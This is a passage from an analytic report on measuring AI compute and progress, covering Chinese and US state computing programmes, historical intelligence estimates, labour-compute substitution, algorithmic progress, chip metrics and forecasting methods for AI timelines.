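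The state can schedule work on much less computing capacity than it can monitor. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives 110 EFLOPS of schedulable capacity, or about 111,000 H100e, which is 7% of the total for the end of 2025. This figure does not cover the whole state programme, because the government can also own computing centres, rent capacity or give orders to companies. Military systems may not be on the platform.

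State support is so widespread that the size of the programme depends heavily on its definition. Tao writes that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, led by technology companies and state-owned enterprises, and that centres with government support must use only Chinese chips. The programme could include a large share of China's new capacity if every subsidised centre counts, or a small fraction of that if only centres working on government tasks do.

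Published budgets can overstate a state's spending on AI. According to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), China plans to invest 3.8 trillion yuan, about $534 billion, in information infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. That sum covers networks as well as data centres, so counting it all as AI spending would give far too high a figure. Procurement notices can instead understate the size of a programme. C4ADS, for example, found only a handful of restricted chips in government records.

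Capacity is also a poor measure of use. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025 年)* (2025) says that the workload of AI computing centres varies widely, and that those built by local governments and state platforms in particular need to deliver more value. Local governments have a reason to build and announce capacity even where demand is weak, so a count of their centres can exaggerate how much AI work the state does.

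CGTN Japanese's *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (2026) gives an official overall utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities in June 2026. If that were the share of AI capacity running at any moment, about 1.6 million H100e would have been busy, almost six times the workload in ChinaTalk's demand-side count. The rate more likely measures something else, such as the share of racks that contain equipment. The 2023 plan used such an indicator when it called for closer scrutiny of new projects in regions below 50%.

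### Surveillance and military use in China

Nick Corvino tries to estimate some state use directly in his demand-side count for ChinaTalk. He assigns 45,000 H100e, running continuously, to a category that combines government surveillance, military-related AI and industrial systems. This category makes up 19% of his estimate of the compute used to serve models, and it is the entry he is least confident in.

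China's surveillance network has a known scale of 600 to 700 million cameras, and recognising the same person across many of them takes a lot of computation. But chips inside the cameras may do much of this computation, and a count of H100e in data centres would not include them. Corvino says military use has essentially no public trace, so he has no comparable figure to start from.

Alongside five large companies and ten medium-sized ones, his training estimate also includes five state and military-related organisations. This last figure is an assumption, as nobody has identified and measured five such training programmes.

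If the surveillance and military category actually needed 135,000 H100e, three times Corvino's figure, the total continuous workload would rise by a third, from the corrected 271,000 to 361,000 H100e. If a fifth of China's chips are in use at any time, as he assumes, the implied national stock would grow by 450,000 H100e. A supply-side count is less vulnerable to this error because it includes chips regardless of who uses them. It also gives a very loose upper limit on military use inside the country.

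### Open and classified programmes in the United States

The United States does not publish a national total like China's. The Star attributes this to private ownership of most of the infrastructure and to differing standards of measurement. The main open programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. Many of those supercomputers existed before the order, so adding the mission's computing power to the laboratories' would count them twice. An executive order provides no new money by itself, because Congress controls spending.

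New machines are easier to interpret. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a planned system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, it would provide 250,000 H100e, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. This is large for a public laboratory, but an announcement gives only the intended size, not how much is running.

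Classified use of commercial models leaves less evidence. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, and said that agencies working with classified information were already using them. A month later the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $200 million would rent about 15,000 H100e for a year. Each contract could buy much less compute than that, because $200 million is a ceiling and also has to pay for staff and software. Total government use could be larger, because intelligence agencies don't have to publish all their contracts.

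Even a correct figure for this use might not add to the national total. If an agency runs a commercial model on a cloud company's chips, those chips are already counted in estimates of what the company owns.

The intelligence budget gives a rough limit on the size of a more ambitious secret programme. The US government disclosed a total of $76.5 billion for the National Intelligence Program in 2024, without a breakdown by project. Renting 1.19 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute, would cost about $16 billion a year at $1.50 per H100e-hour. That is about a fifth of the budget, and would be hard to fund without large cuts elsewhere. Renting 100,000 H100e would cost $1.3 billion a year, less than 2% of the budget, which is too little to detect from the published total. Defence spending is much larger, so a bigger programme could go unnoticed there.

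Government testing of unreleased models, such as CAISI's, is separate from both kinds of programme, because a government can test a model without using it for its own work. Some tests are classified. In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had been testing one of the company's models since April for knowledge about nuclear weapons. Outsiders did not learn the detailed results.

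### The lithography machine that became public late

A Chinese chip project shows how long a large state effort can remain hidden. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the type used to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of these machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

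The team completed the machine in early 2025, most of a year before the public heard of it. Asia Times relays that Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, with thousands of engineers. According to the Reuters summary in Climateer Invest's *Highest High Tech* (2025), former ASML engineers built the machine in Shenzhen, where it fills a factory floor.

In April 2025, after the prototype was complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. He may still be right about a machine fit for mass production, because the prototype had not made a working chip and China had trouble matching the precision of Western optics. Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic than the government's target of 2028. Treating the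 leak as proof that China could now make the most advanced chips would have overestimated the project about as badly as others had previously underestimated it.

The case is good evidence that thousands of people can work on a state project without the public knowing. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide a large AI training centre. The prototype needed one factory floor, whereas 100,000 H100s with their supporting equipment draw about 145 MW, which requires conspicuous power and cooling. But a state could secretly use part of an existing commercial site instead of building a new one, and a satellite image would not show the difference.

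### The missile gap

For most secret programmes, outsiders never learn how accurate their estimates were. The American "missile gap" estimates are an exception, because later intelligence showed they were wrong and the government has since declassified them.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In December the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have up to ten prototype missiles in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought 100 missiles could follow about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ones, somewhere between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

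In June 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for long-range missiles. On 21 September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, after new satellite photographs had covered many of the places where launchers might have been. Later accounts put the true number at about half a dozen, which left the Soviet Union behind the United States in long-range missiles.

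The forecast's main problem was that it estimated what Soviet industry could produce if missiles had very high priority, but many readers took it as a prediction of what industry would produce. Its range of dates allowed for uncertainty about how fast the Soviets could build missiles, but not about whether they would. Soviet leaders chose to build only a few of their first missile, which was huge and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better design. More precise data on Soviet factories would have narrowed the estimate of production capacity without revealing that choice.

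The agencies' interests may have made the problem worse. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for higher Soviet numbers than the Army and Navy did. Intelligence estimates can also understate a programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

China's 1.6 million H100e, like Soviet factory capacity in the 1957 estimate, set an upper limit on what the state could do. They are not evidence that it has decided to use the chips inside the country for a military or national project. Photographs settled the missile question because a launcher has a recognisable shape and only one purpose, whereas a data centre looks the same whether its chips serve shoppers or train a model for the army.

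## How far other inputs can replace compute

Even a perfect count of a developer's chips would not show how fast its models will improve, because other inputs can replace some compute. A developer short of chips can look for more efficient algorithms, hire more researchers or have AI do some of the research. It can also let its models compute for longer on each task, copy from stronger models or link many weak chips together. Nobody knows how much compute each of these replaces.

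### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to describe how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula gives research output Y from labour L and compute K:

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r), with elasticity 1/(1 − r)

The weight a sets the importance of labour relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are *complements*, and the scarcer input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, Y = L^a × K^(1−a).

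Suppose a is 0.5, L, K and Y all start at 1, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. More labour shrinks only the first term in that denominator, so output can never exceed 2.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Output at elasticity 2 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
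|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

Under the same formula, if a developer loses 90% of its compute to export controls and the elasticity is 2, its output falls to 43% of the original level, and 2.8 times as many researchers would fully restore it. If the elasticity is 0.5, output falls to 18%, and no number of researchers could raise it above 20% of the original level.

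The result also depends on the weight given to labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the Cobb–Douglas form with a labour weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending in US data. Ten times the labour then gives 5 times the output. In AI development, computing takes a much larger share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour weight of one third, ten times the labour gives only 2.2 times the output.

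### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more of an input when that input becomes relatively cheaper, and the elasticity can be calculated from the size of the shift. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

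With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But researchers may have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

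The results differ because raw compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of an operation halves while frontier models become ten times larger, a frontier experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages to compute. Since raw compute had become cheaper, this is what one would expect if it were a substitute for researchers. But the shift also meant spending more on experiments as they became more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not replace them.

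The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company and year, and wages, compute prices and model sizes mostly moved along steady trends. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no variation in that input. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit of the experiments version (an R² of 0.98) is no reason to prefer it.

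The assumed ratio also looks doubtful. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This implies that other research used nine times as much compute as those runs, although the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would cancel out if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

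The estimate for raw compute is also fragile. Calculating compute prices another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67. The estimate from the experiments version stays at or below 0.13 in all the checks, but they all keep that version's questionable assumption about research compute.

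More years of similar data would not settle which version is right. A company could learn more by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

The answer matters most if AI becomes able to replace human researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at a speed of

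θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort from the elasticity formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier improvements affect the search for new ones, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If labour and compute are substitutes, effort grows along with A, and progress becomes explosive if φ + λ is above 1. If they are complements, fixed compute limits effort, so φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

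### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. Threefold progress in a year means reaching the same capability takes a third as much compute as it did a year earlier. Published estimates range from almost no progress to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimated progress per year | What it measures |
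|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training only |
| 1.5 times at small scale, 2.5 times at frontier scale | Pre-training, measured separately by scale |
| 3.5 times, or 10 times in a later estimate | The whole training process |
| About 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50 | Compute needed for a given score on the scale behind the ECI |
| 16 to 60 times | Compute needed to catch up with a level that others have already reached |

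Cunningham and colleagues collected the estimates in the first three rows, and the fourth row comes from Ho and colleagues. The pre-training estimates exclude improvements in post-training, which account for many recent gains. Estimates based on benchmark scores include these, along with better data and any training aimed at the benchmarks. The figures for catching up are highest because a follower can use published methods and another model's answers, neither of which helps a developer already in front.

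The estimate of how long a lead in compute lasts depends on the definition used. If a developer's compute stays fixed at a tenth of what the leader uses now, and its training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, it reaches the leader's current level in about 25 months. This falls to about 15 months at 6-fold a year, 12 months at 10-fold and 7 months at 60-fold. These periods measure the delay in reaching today's frontier rather than the time needed to catch up, because the leader will have advanced by then.

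Outsiders cannot observe most companies' algorithms, so they usually credit algorithms with whatever improvement compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope at which ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would add 10.5 points a year at that slope. Threefold algorithmic progress each year would add another 7.1, for a total of 17.6 points a year, close to the recent trend of 15 to 19.

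But if training compute had not grown, 15-fold algorithmic progress would produce the same 17.6 points. Analysts cannot tell these cases apart without reliable compute figures, which are scarce for closed models released since 2024. An analyst who overestimates a new model's compute therefore underestimates algorithmic progress. These two errors cancel in the score trend as long as compute growth does not change.

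The simple sum also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 times suggest otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A (algorithms) and T (training run size) are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 leaves capability at 100, but raising both to 100 lifts it to 10,000. In this case better algorithms cannot replace compute, because they need large training runs to be useful. An analyst could easily miss this when studying years in which A and T grew together.

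### When AI supplies the research labour

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. The last quantity is 6.5 ECI points per e-fold increase, which is equivalent to about 15 points per tenfold increase. The middle quantity must then be above 1/6.5, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

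Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the Claude model of February 2025. Spread evenly over those points, the gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs compute too. However, they think the effect of AI on productivity is increasing, so the average may understate it for the latest models.

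Their conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on their assumption that algorithms improve threefold a year. If the true rate were sixfold and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 9%, the same as the rough estimate from Anthropic's staff. At tenfold, it would fall to 7%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The comparison therefore can't rule out self-sustaining progress.

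AI labour also needs chips, so it is only a partial replacement for compute. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $150,000 per researcher. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer with few chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of the experiments they propose.

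Human labour can remain a limit too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that complement one another. Better AI can do more work per chip, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. Suppose researchers divide their time equally among ten tasks, and every project needs a fixed amount of each. If AI takes over nine without using any of the researchers' time, they can spend all of it on the tenth, so progress can become at most ten times as fast. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results can't show whether chips would impose a lower limit.

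### More computation per task

A model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer or attempting a task several times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a 2023 Epoch AI study that one ECI point is equivalent to a 16–35% increase in the compute used to run the model. By that estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be 15 points weaker and would need roughly 9 to 90 times as much compute on every task to make up the difference.

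That may be worthwhile for a few difficult research problems, but it would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users. The estimate is old and combines studies of different tasks and models. A more recent example is the 4.4 points that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained from extended thinking. On the same slope, doubling its training compute would have given about the same improvement.

Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Because companies rarely publish efficiency figures, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* estimates how much better algorithms contributed from the prices of open models. But prices follow costs closely only if providers compete strongly, and cheaper hardware also lowers prices. A 900-fold fall in price therefore does not mean that the same chips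 can do 900 times as much work.

Customers also compete for this capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. A company that wants its models to think longer may therefore have to serve fewer customers.

### Copying from a stronger model

Distillation can save a developer much of the compute that went into the stronger model. DeepSeek measured this in January 2025 using two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It trained one with reinforcement learning and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model.

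| Test | Own reinforcement learning | Copying from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 78% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 43% |

Copying closed most of the gap in mathematics and programming but less than half in science, where the questions require more factual knowledge and a small model has less room to store it. These results are good evidence that copying can transfer a skill with little compute, but the conditions were favourable. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, which closed developers often hide. The three tests also don't cover long computer tasks or research.

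Anthropic accuses MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, over 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much these exchanges improved its models. The four-month lag of open-weight models could result from extensive copying or from developers working independently with similar methods.

Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it helps a follower catch up but doesn't provide a way to go further. If developers keep their best models internal, followers can copy only the older public ones, and may fall further behind the true frontier even while their gap to the best public models stays the same.

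### Weaker chips and the limits of H100-equivalents

Enough weak chips can match the rated speed of a few strong ones, but they have to exchange more data. Suppose 1,000 fast chips complete one step of a training run in 1 second, with 0.9 seconds spent on calculation and 0.1 on communication. With 10,000 chips at a tenth of the speed, the calculation still takes 0.9 seconds. If communication time grew in proportion to the number of chips, it would rise to 1 second, and the whole step would take 1.9 seconds. Faster links could reduce the loss. The larger fleet would also usually need more electricity, as at Huawei's Horinger site.

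H100-equivalents compare chips only by rated arithmetic speed, but generating text also depends heavily on memory. A chip has to read the model's parameters to produce a token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading a 30-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers takes about 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.03 milliseconds. When a chip serves hundreds of users at once, it can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them, but it must still store and read each user's conversation separately.

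This is why Nvidia's H20 serves models better than its H100e figure suggests. The same problem affects comparisons with the chips in the roadmap Huawei announced in September 2025.

| Chip | 8-bit rated speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned for late 2026 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 960, planned for late 2027 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
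| Huawei Ascend 970, planned for late 2028 | 2.0 | 4.3 |

China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100e by rated speed but have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s. An H100e-based estimate of how many users they could serve may therefore be wrong by up to a factor of eight. Rated speed is the better guide for pre-training, which involves far more arithmetic for each parameter a chip reads. Huawei's figures are plans, and they don't show how well its software and the links between its chips will work.

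The choice of number format adds another uncertainty. IFP, a think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, and the two count the same in H100e. It estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American advantage in compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China buys and how widely developers adopt 4-bit numbers. Blackwell chips run faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but the older H200 does not, so wider use of 4-bit numbers could increase the American lead even if neither country bought more chips.

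Epoch AI introduced the *Inference Performance Index* in November 2026 to account for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many AI agent requests a chip can serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, gives the assumed workload as requests that each have 262,000 tokens of earlier context in memory and add about 1,000 new ones. An Nvidia GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200 on this measure, although Blackwell chips count as only about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each.

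In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li applied the index to all AI chips sold. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold, while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The newer Blackwell chips explain most of the difference, because they supplied 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the rated compute.

The 90% range for the growth in agent capacity, 4.2- to 5.1-fold, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold, but not the possibility that the index overrates some chips. In a check with the Kimi K3 model, GB300s delivered about half the predicted output. Growth would be the same if every chip fell short by half, but about 3.5-fold if only the B300 and GB300 did, assuming that the fleet contained hardly any of them a year earlier.

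A chip's usefulness also depends on the workload. SemiAnalysis explains that long agent conversations fill memory and force systems to move stored data between chips, which short exchanges largely avoid. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes wide variation in how much arithmetic agents need per unit of memory and bandwidth. Li's index is therefore better than H100e for comparing fleets that run long agent tasks, but neither measure can rank chips for every use.

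Assuming another year of 4.6-fold growth would probably overestimate agent capacity. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Epoch AI also expects each chip in Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to provide about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, compared with the eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

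## From incomplete estimates to forecasts

A forecast of AI development starts from estimates of present capability, compute and pace of progress, so gaps in those estimates carry over into the forecast. It also relies on assumptions about what will change. Forecasters mostly extend a measured trend, simulate development from inputs such as investment, ask people for probabilities, or write a detailed scenario.

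| Approach | What goes in | Where hidden models and compute enter | What the error range covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Dated scores, mostly of released models | Mostly left out, so the forecast is about future public models | Noise around the fitted line |
| Simulation | Ranges for investment, chips and research speed | As guessed inputs | The ranges of the inputs, within one set of equations |
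| Panel or platform | People's probabilities and dates | Through each person's own guess | Each person's doubt, or the disagreement among them |
| Scenario | One consistent story with dates and numbers | As specific figures that the writers choose | Usually nothing |

### Extending a measured trend

In January 2026, METR (2026) fitted exponential trends to the time horizons of leading models, meaning the task lengths at which they succeed half the time. The trends depended on which models were included. If the best horizon is 16 hours in December 2026, extending each trend by a year shows how much this matters.

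| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.86 | 58 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.79 | 111 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.12 | 278 hours |

All three fits use the same METR table, so the nearly fivefold spread comes from the choice of period, and there are reasonable arguments for each. The long period covers several changes in how developers train models, so a trend fitted to it is less likely to reflect a temporary spurt. The short period reflects the methods developers use now. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of compute spending.

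METR's published range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 77 to 170 hours after a year. Both 58 and 278 hours fall outside that forecast range. METR calculates the doubling-time range by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of tasks and test runs from the existing ones and refitting the line each time. This shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and runs were sampled, but not how much it depends on the choice of period, because every refit uses the same one.

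The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and has estimated how long the others take.

Newer data have not settled which period to use. Poleg gives doubling times of about 188 and 129 days from METR's later results file, which has observations up to April 2026. At these rates, 16 hours would grow to 61 or 114 hours. These forecasts are almost the same as before, and the long and short periods still give very different results.

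A trend in public scores also leaves out the models that developers are holding back. Adding them can change the estimate. According to thezvi, including them raised the measured speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

### Combining several trends in one range

A forecaster who can't decide between the three fits can include all of them. The *variance* of a forecast is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, and it splits into two parts:

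total variance = average variance within models + variance between models

Variance within models is the noise each model includes. Variance between models measures how far apart their central forecasts are, so it captures some of the structural uncertainty.

Horizons grow by multiplication, so the calculation is easier in doublings than in hours. The three fits give 1.86, 2.79 and 4.12 doublings, with a mean of 2.92. Their squared distances from the mean are 1.13, 0.02 and 1.43. With equal weights, the variance between the fits is 0.86.

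If METR's range of 107 to 161 days is a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 0.3 doublings, which gives a variance of 0.09. If the other two fits have the same variance, the total variance is 0.95, and nine-tenths of it comes from the choice of period. Testing the same models on thousands more tasks of the same kind could remove only the remaining tenth.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, adds a variance of about 0.47 to every fit. This brings the total variance to 1.42, and the choice of period accounts for 61% of it. Assuming the forecast follows a normal distribution when measured in doublings, the central forecast is 121 hours and the 90% range is about 31 to 470 hours.

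Even this wide range covers only the three listed models, at chosen weights. A forecaster who considers only one model gets a narrow range because leaving out the alternatives sets the variance between models to zero. All three models also assume steady exponential growth, so none allows for AI speeding up its own development.

### Simulating the number of large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separates the two kinds of uncertainty when projecting how many notable models will have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It first estimates the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying investment in the largest cluster by computing speed per dollar and by the length of the run. It then spreads the year's other models below that size, following the pattern of past years, and counts all the models above the threshold.

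The 80% intervals come from probability ranges for three of the inputs: computing speed per dollar, the length of the training run and the past pattern of model sizes. Epoch AI varies the other three inputs (investment, the total number of models and the number close in size to the largest) in separate scenarios.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
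|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

This layout shows that the ninefold difference in 2030 comes from how the industry develops rather than from noisy data. Epoch AI doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so anyone who wants a single range has to weight them.

Epoch AI also tested how sensitive the count is to each input by moving one at a time from its low to its high value. Using the 2010 pattern of model sizes instead of the 2017 pattern could change the count by a factor of 2, while hardware efficiency and training time hardly mattered. Varying one input at a time misses the effect of inputs that move together, such as high investment that also speeds up chip design, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't model such links.

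Epoch AI tested the projection by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds, or 8.5 when the data ended in 2019. These results are encouraging, but Epoch AI extended a simple trend in training compute instead of deriving the trend from investment, so the check tested only part of the method.

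The projection leaves out models that developers never reveal. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that the largest models of any period would probably be public knowledge. That assumption is weaker now. Secrecy also makes the forecast hard to check. If Epoch AI's records show ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027, the conservative scenario may have been right, or developers may have trained thirty such models and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate their compute.

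*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) divides the world's total AI compute among models. It forecasts 81 released models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 about a year earlier.

Kumar and Manning's interval is probably too narrow. Their two sources put the growth of AI compute at 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produced an average of 4.1-fold, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In 90% of the simulations, the growth rate falls between 3.3 and 4.9, far below the 6.3-fold estimate. Over four years, the higher rate would give 12 times as much compute as the lower. Kumar and Manning call the weighting subjective and show results for other weights. If they had picked one of the two rates in each run, as in the mixture of smuggling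 estimates, the interval would have reflected the disagreement between the sources.

### Simulating AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more ambitious simulation in which AI helps develop its successors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses it to forecast the arrival of the *automated coder*, an AI that codes so well that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

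They also describe a simpler version with three inputs. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months. Raising (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Arrival |
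|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The first and last rows apply the same formula to other figures in the update. Uncertainty about the level and growth of uplift therefore moves the date by three years.

The AI Futures Project also anchored its full model to time horizons and to company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, but it is a fairly weak one because the same people chose the inputs for every method. They concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before he set his uplift figures.

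Halstead thought the model's output was too confident, so he lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This is a rough way to account for how much forecasts might vary between models when nobody has built the alternative models.

### A surprise that the model had almost ruled out

In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, which tested the simulation sooner than its developers expected. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured a rate of 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would give a rate of 1.72. This matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive from the report in *Q3.5 Timelines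 Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

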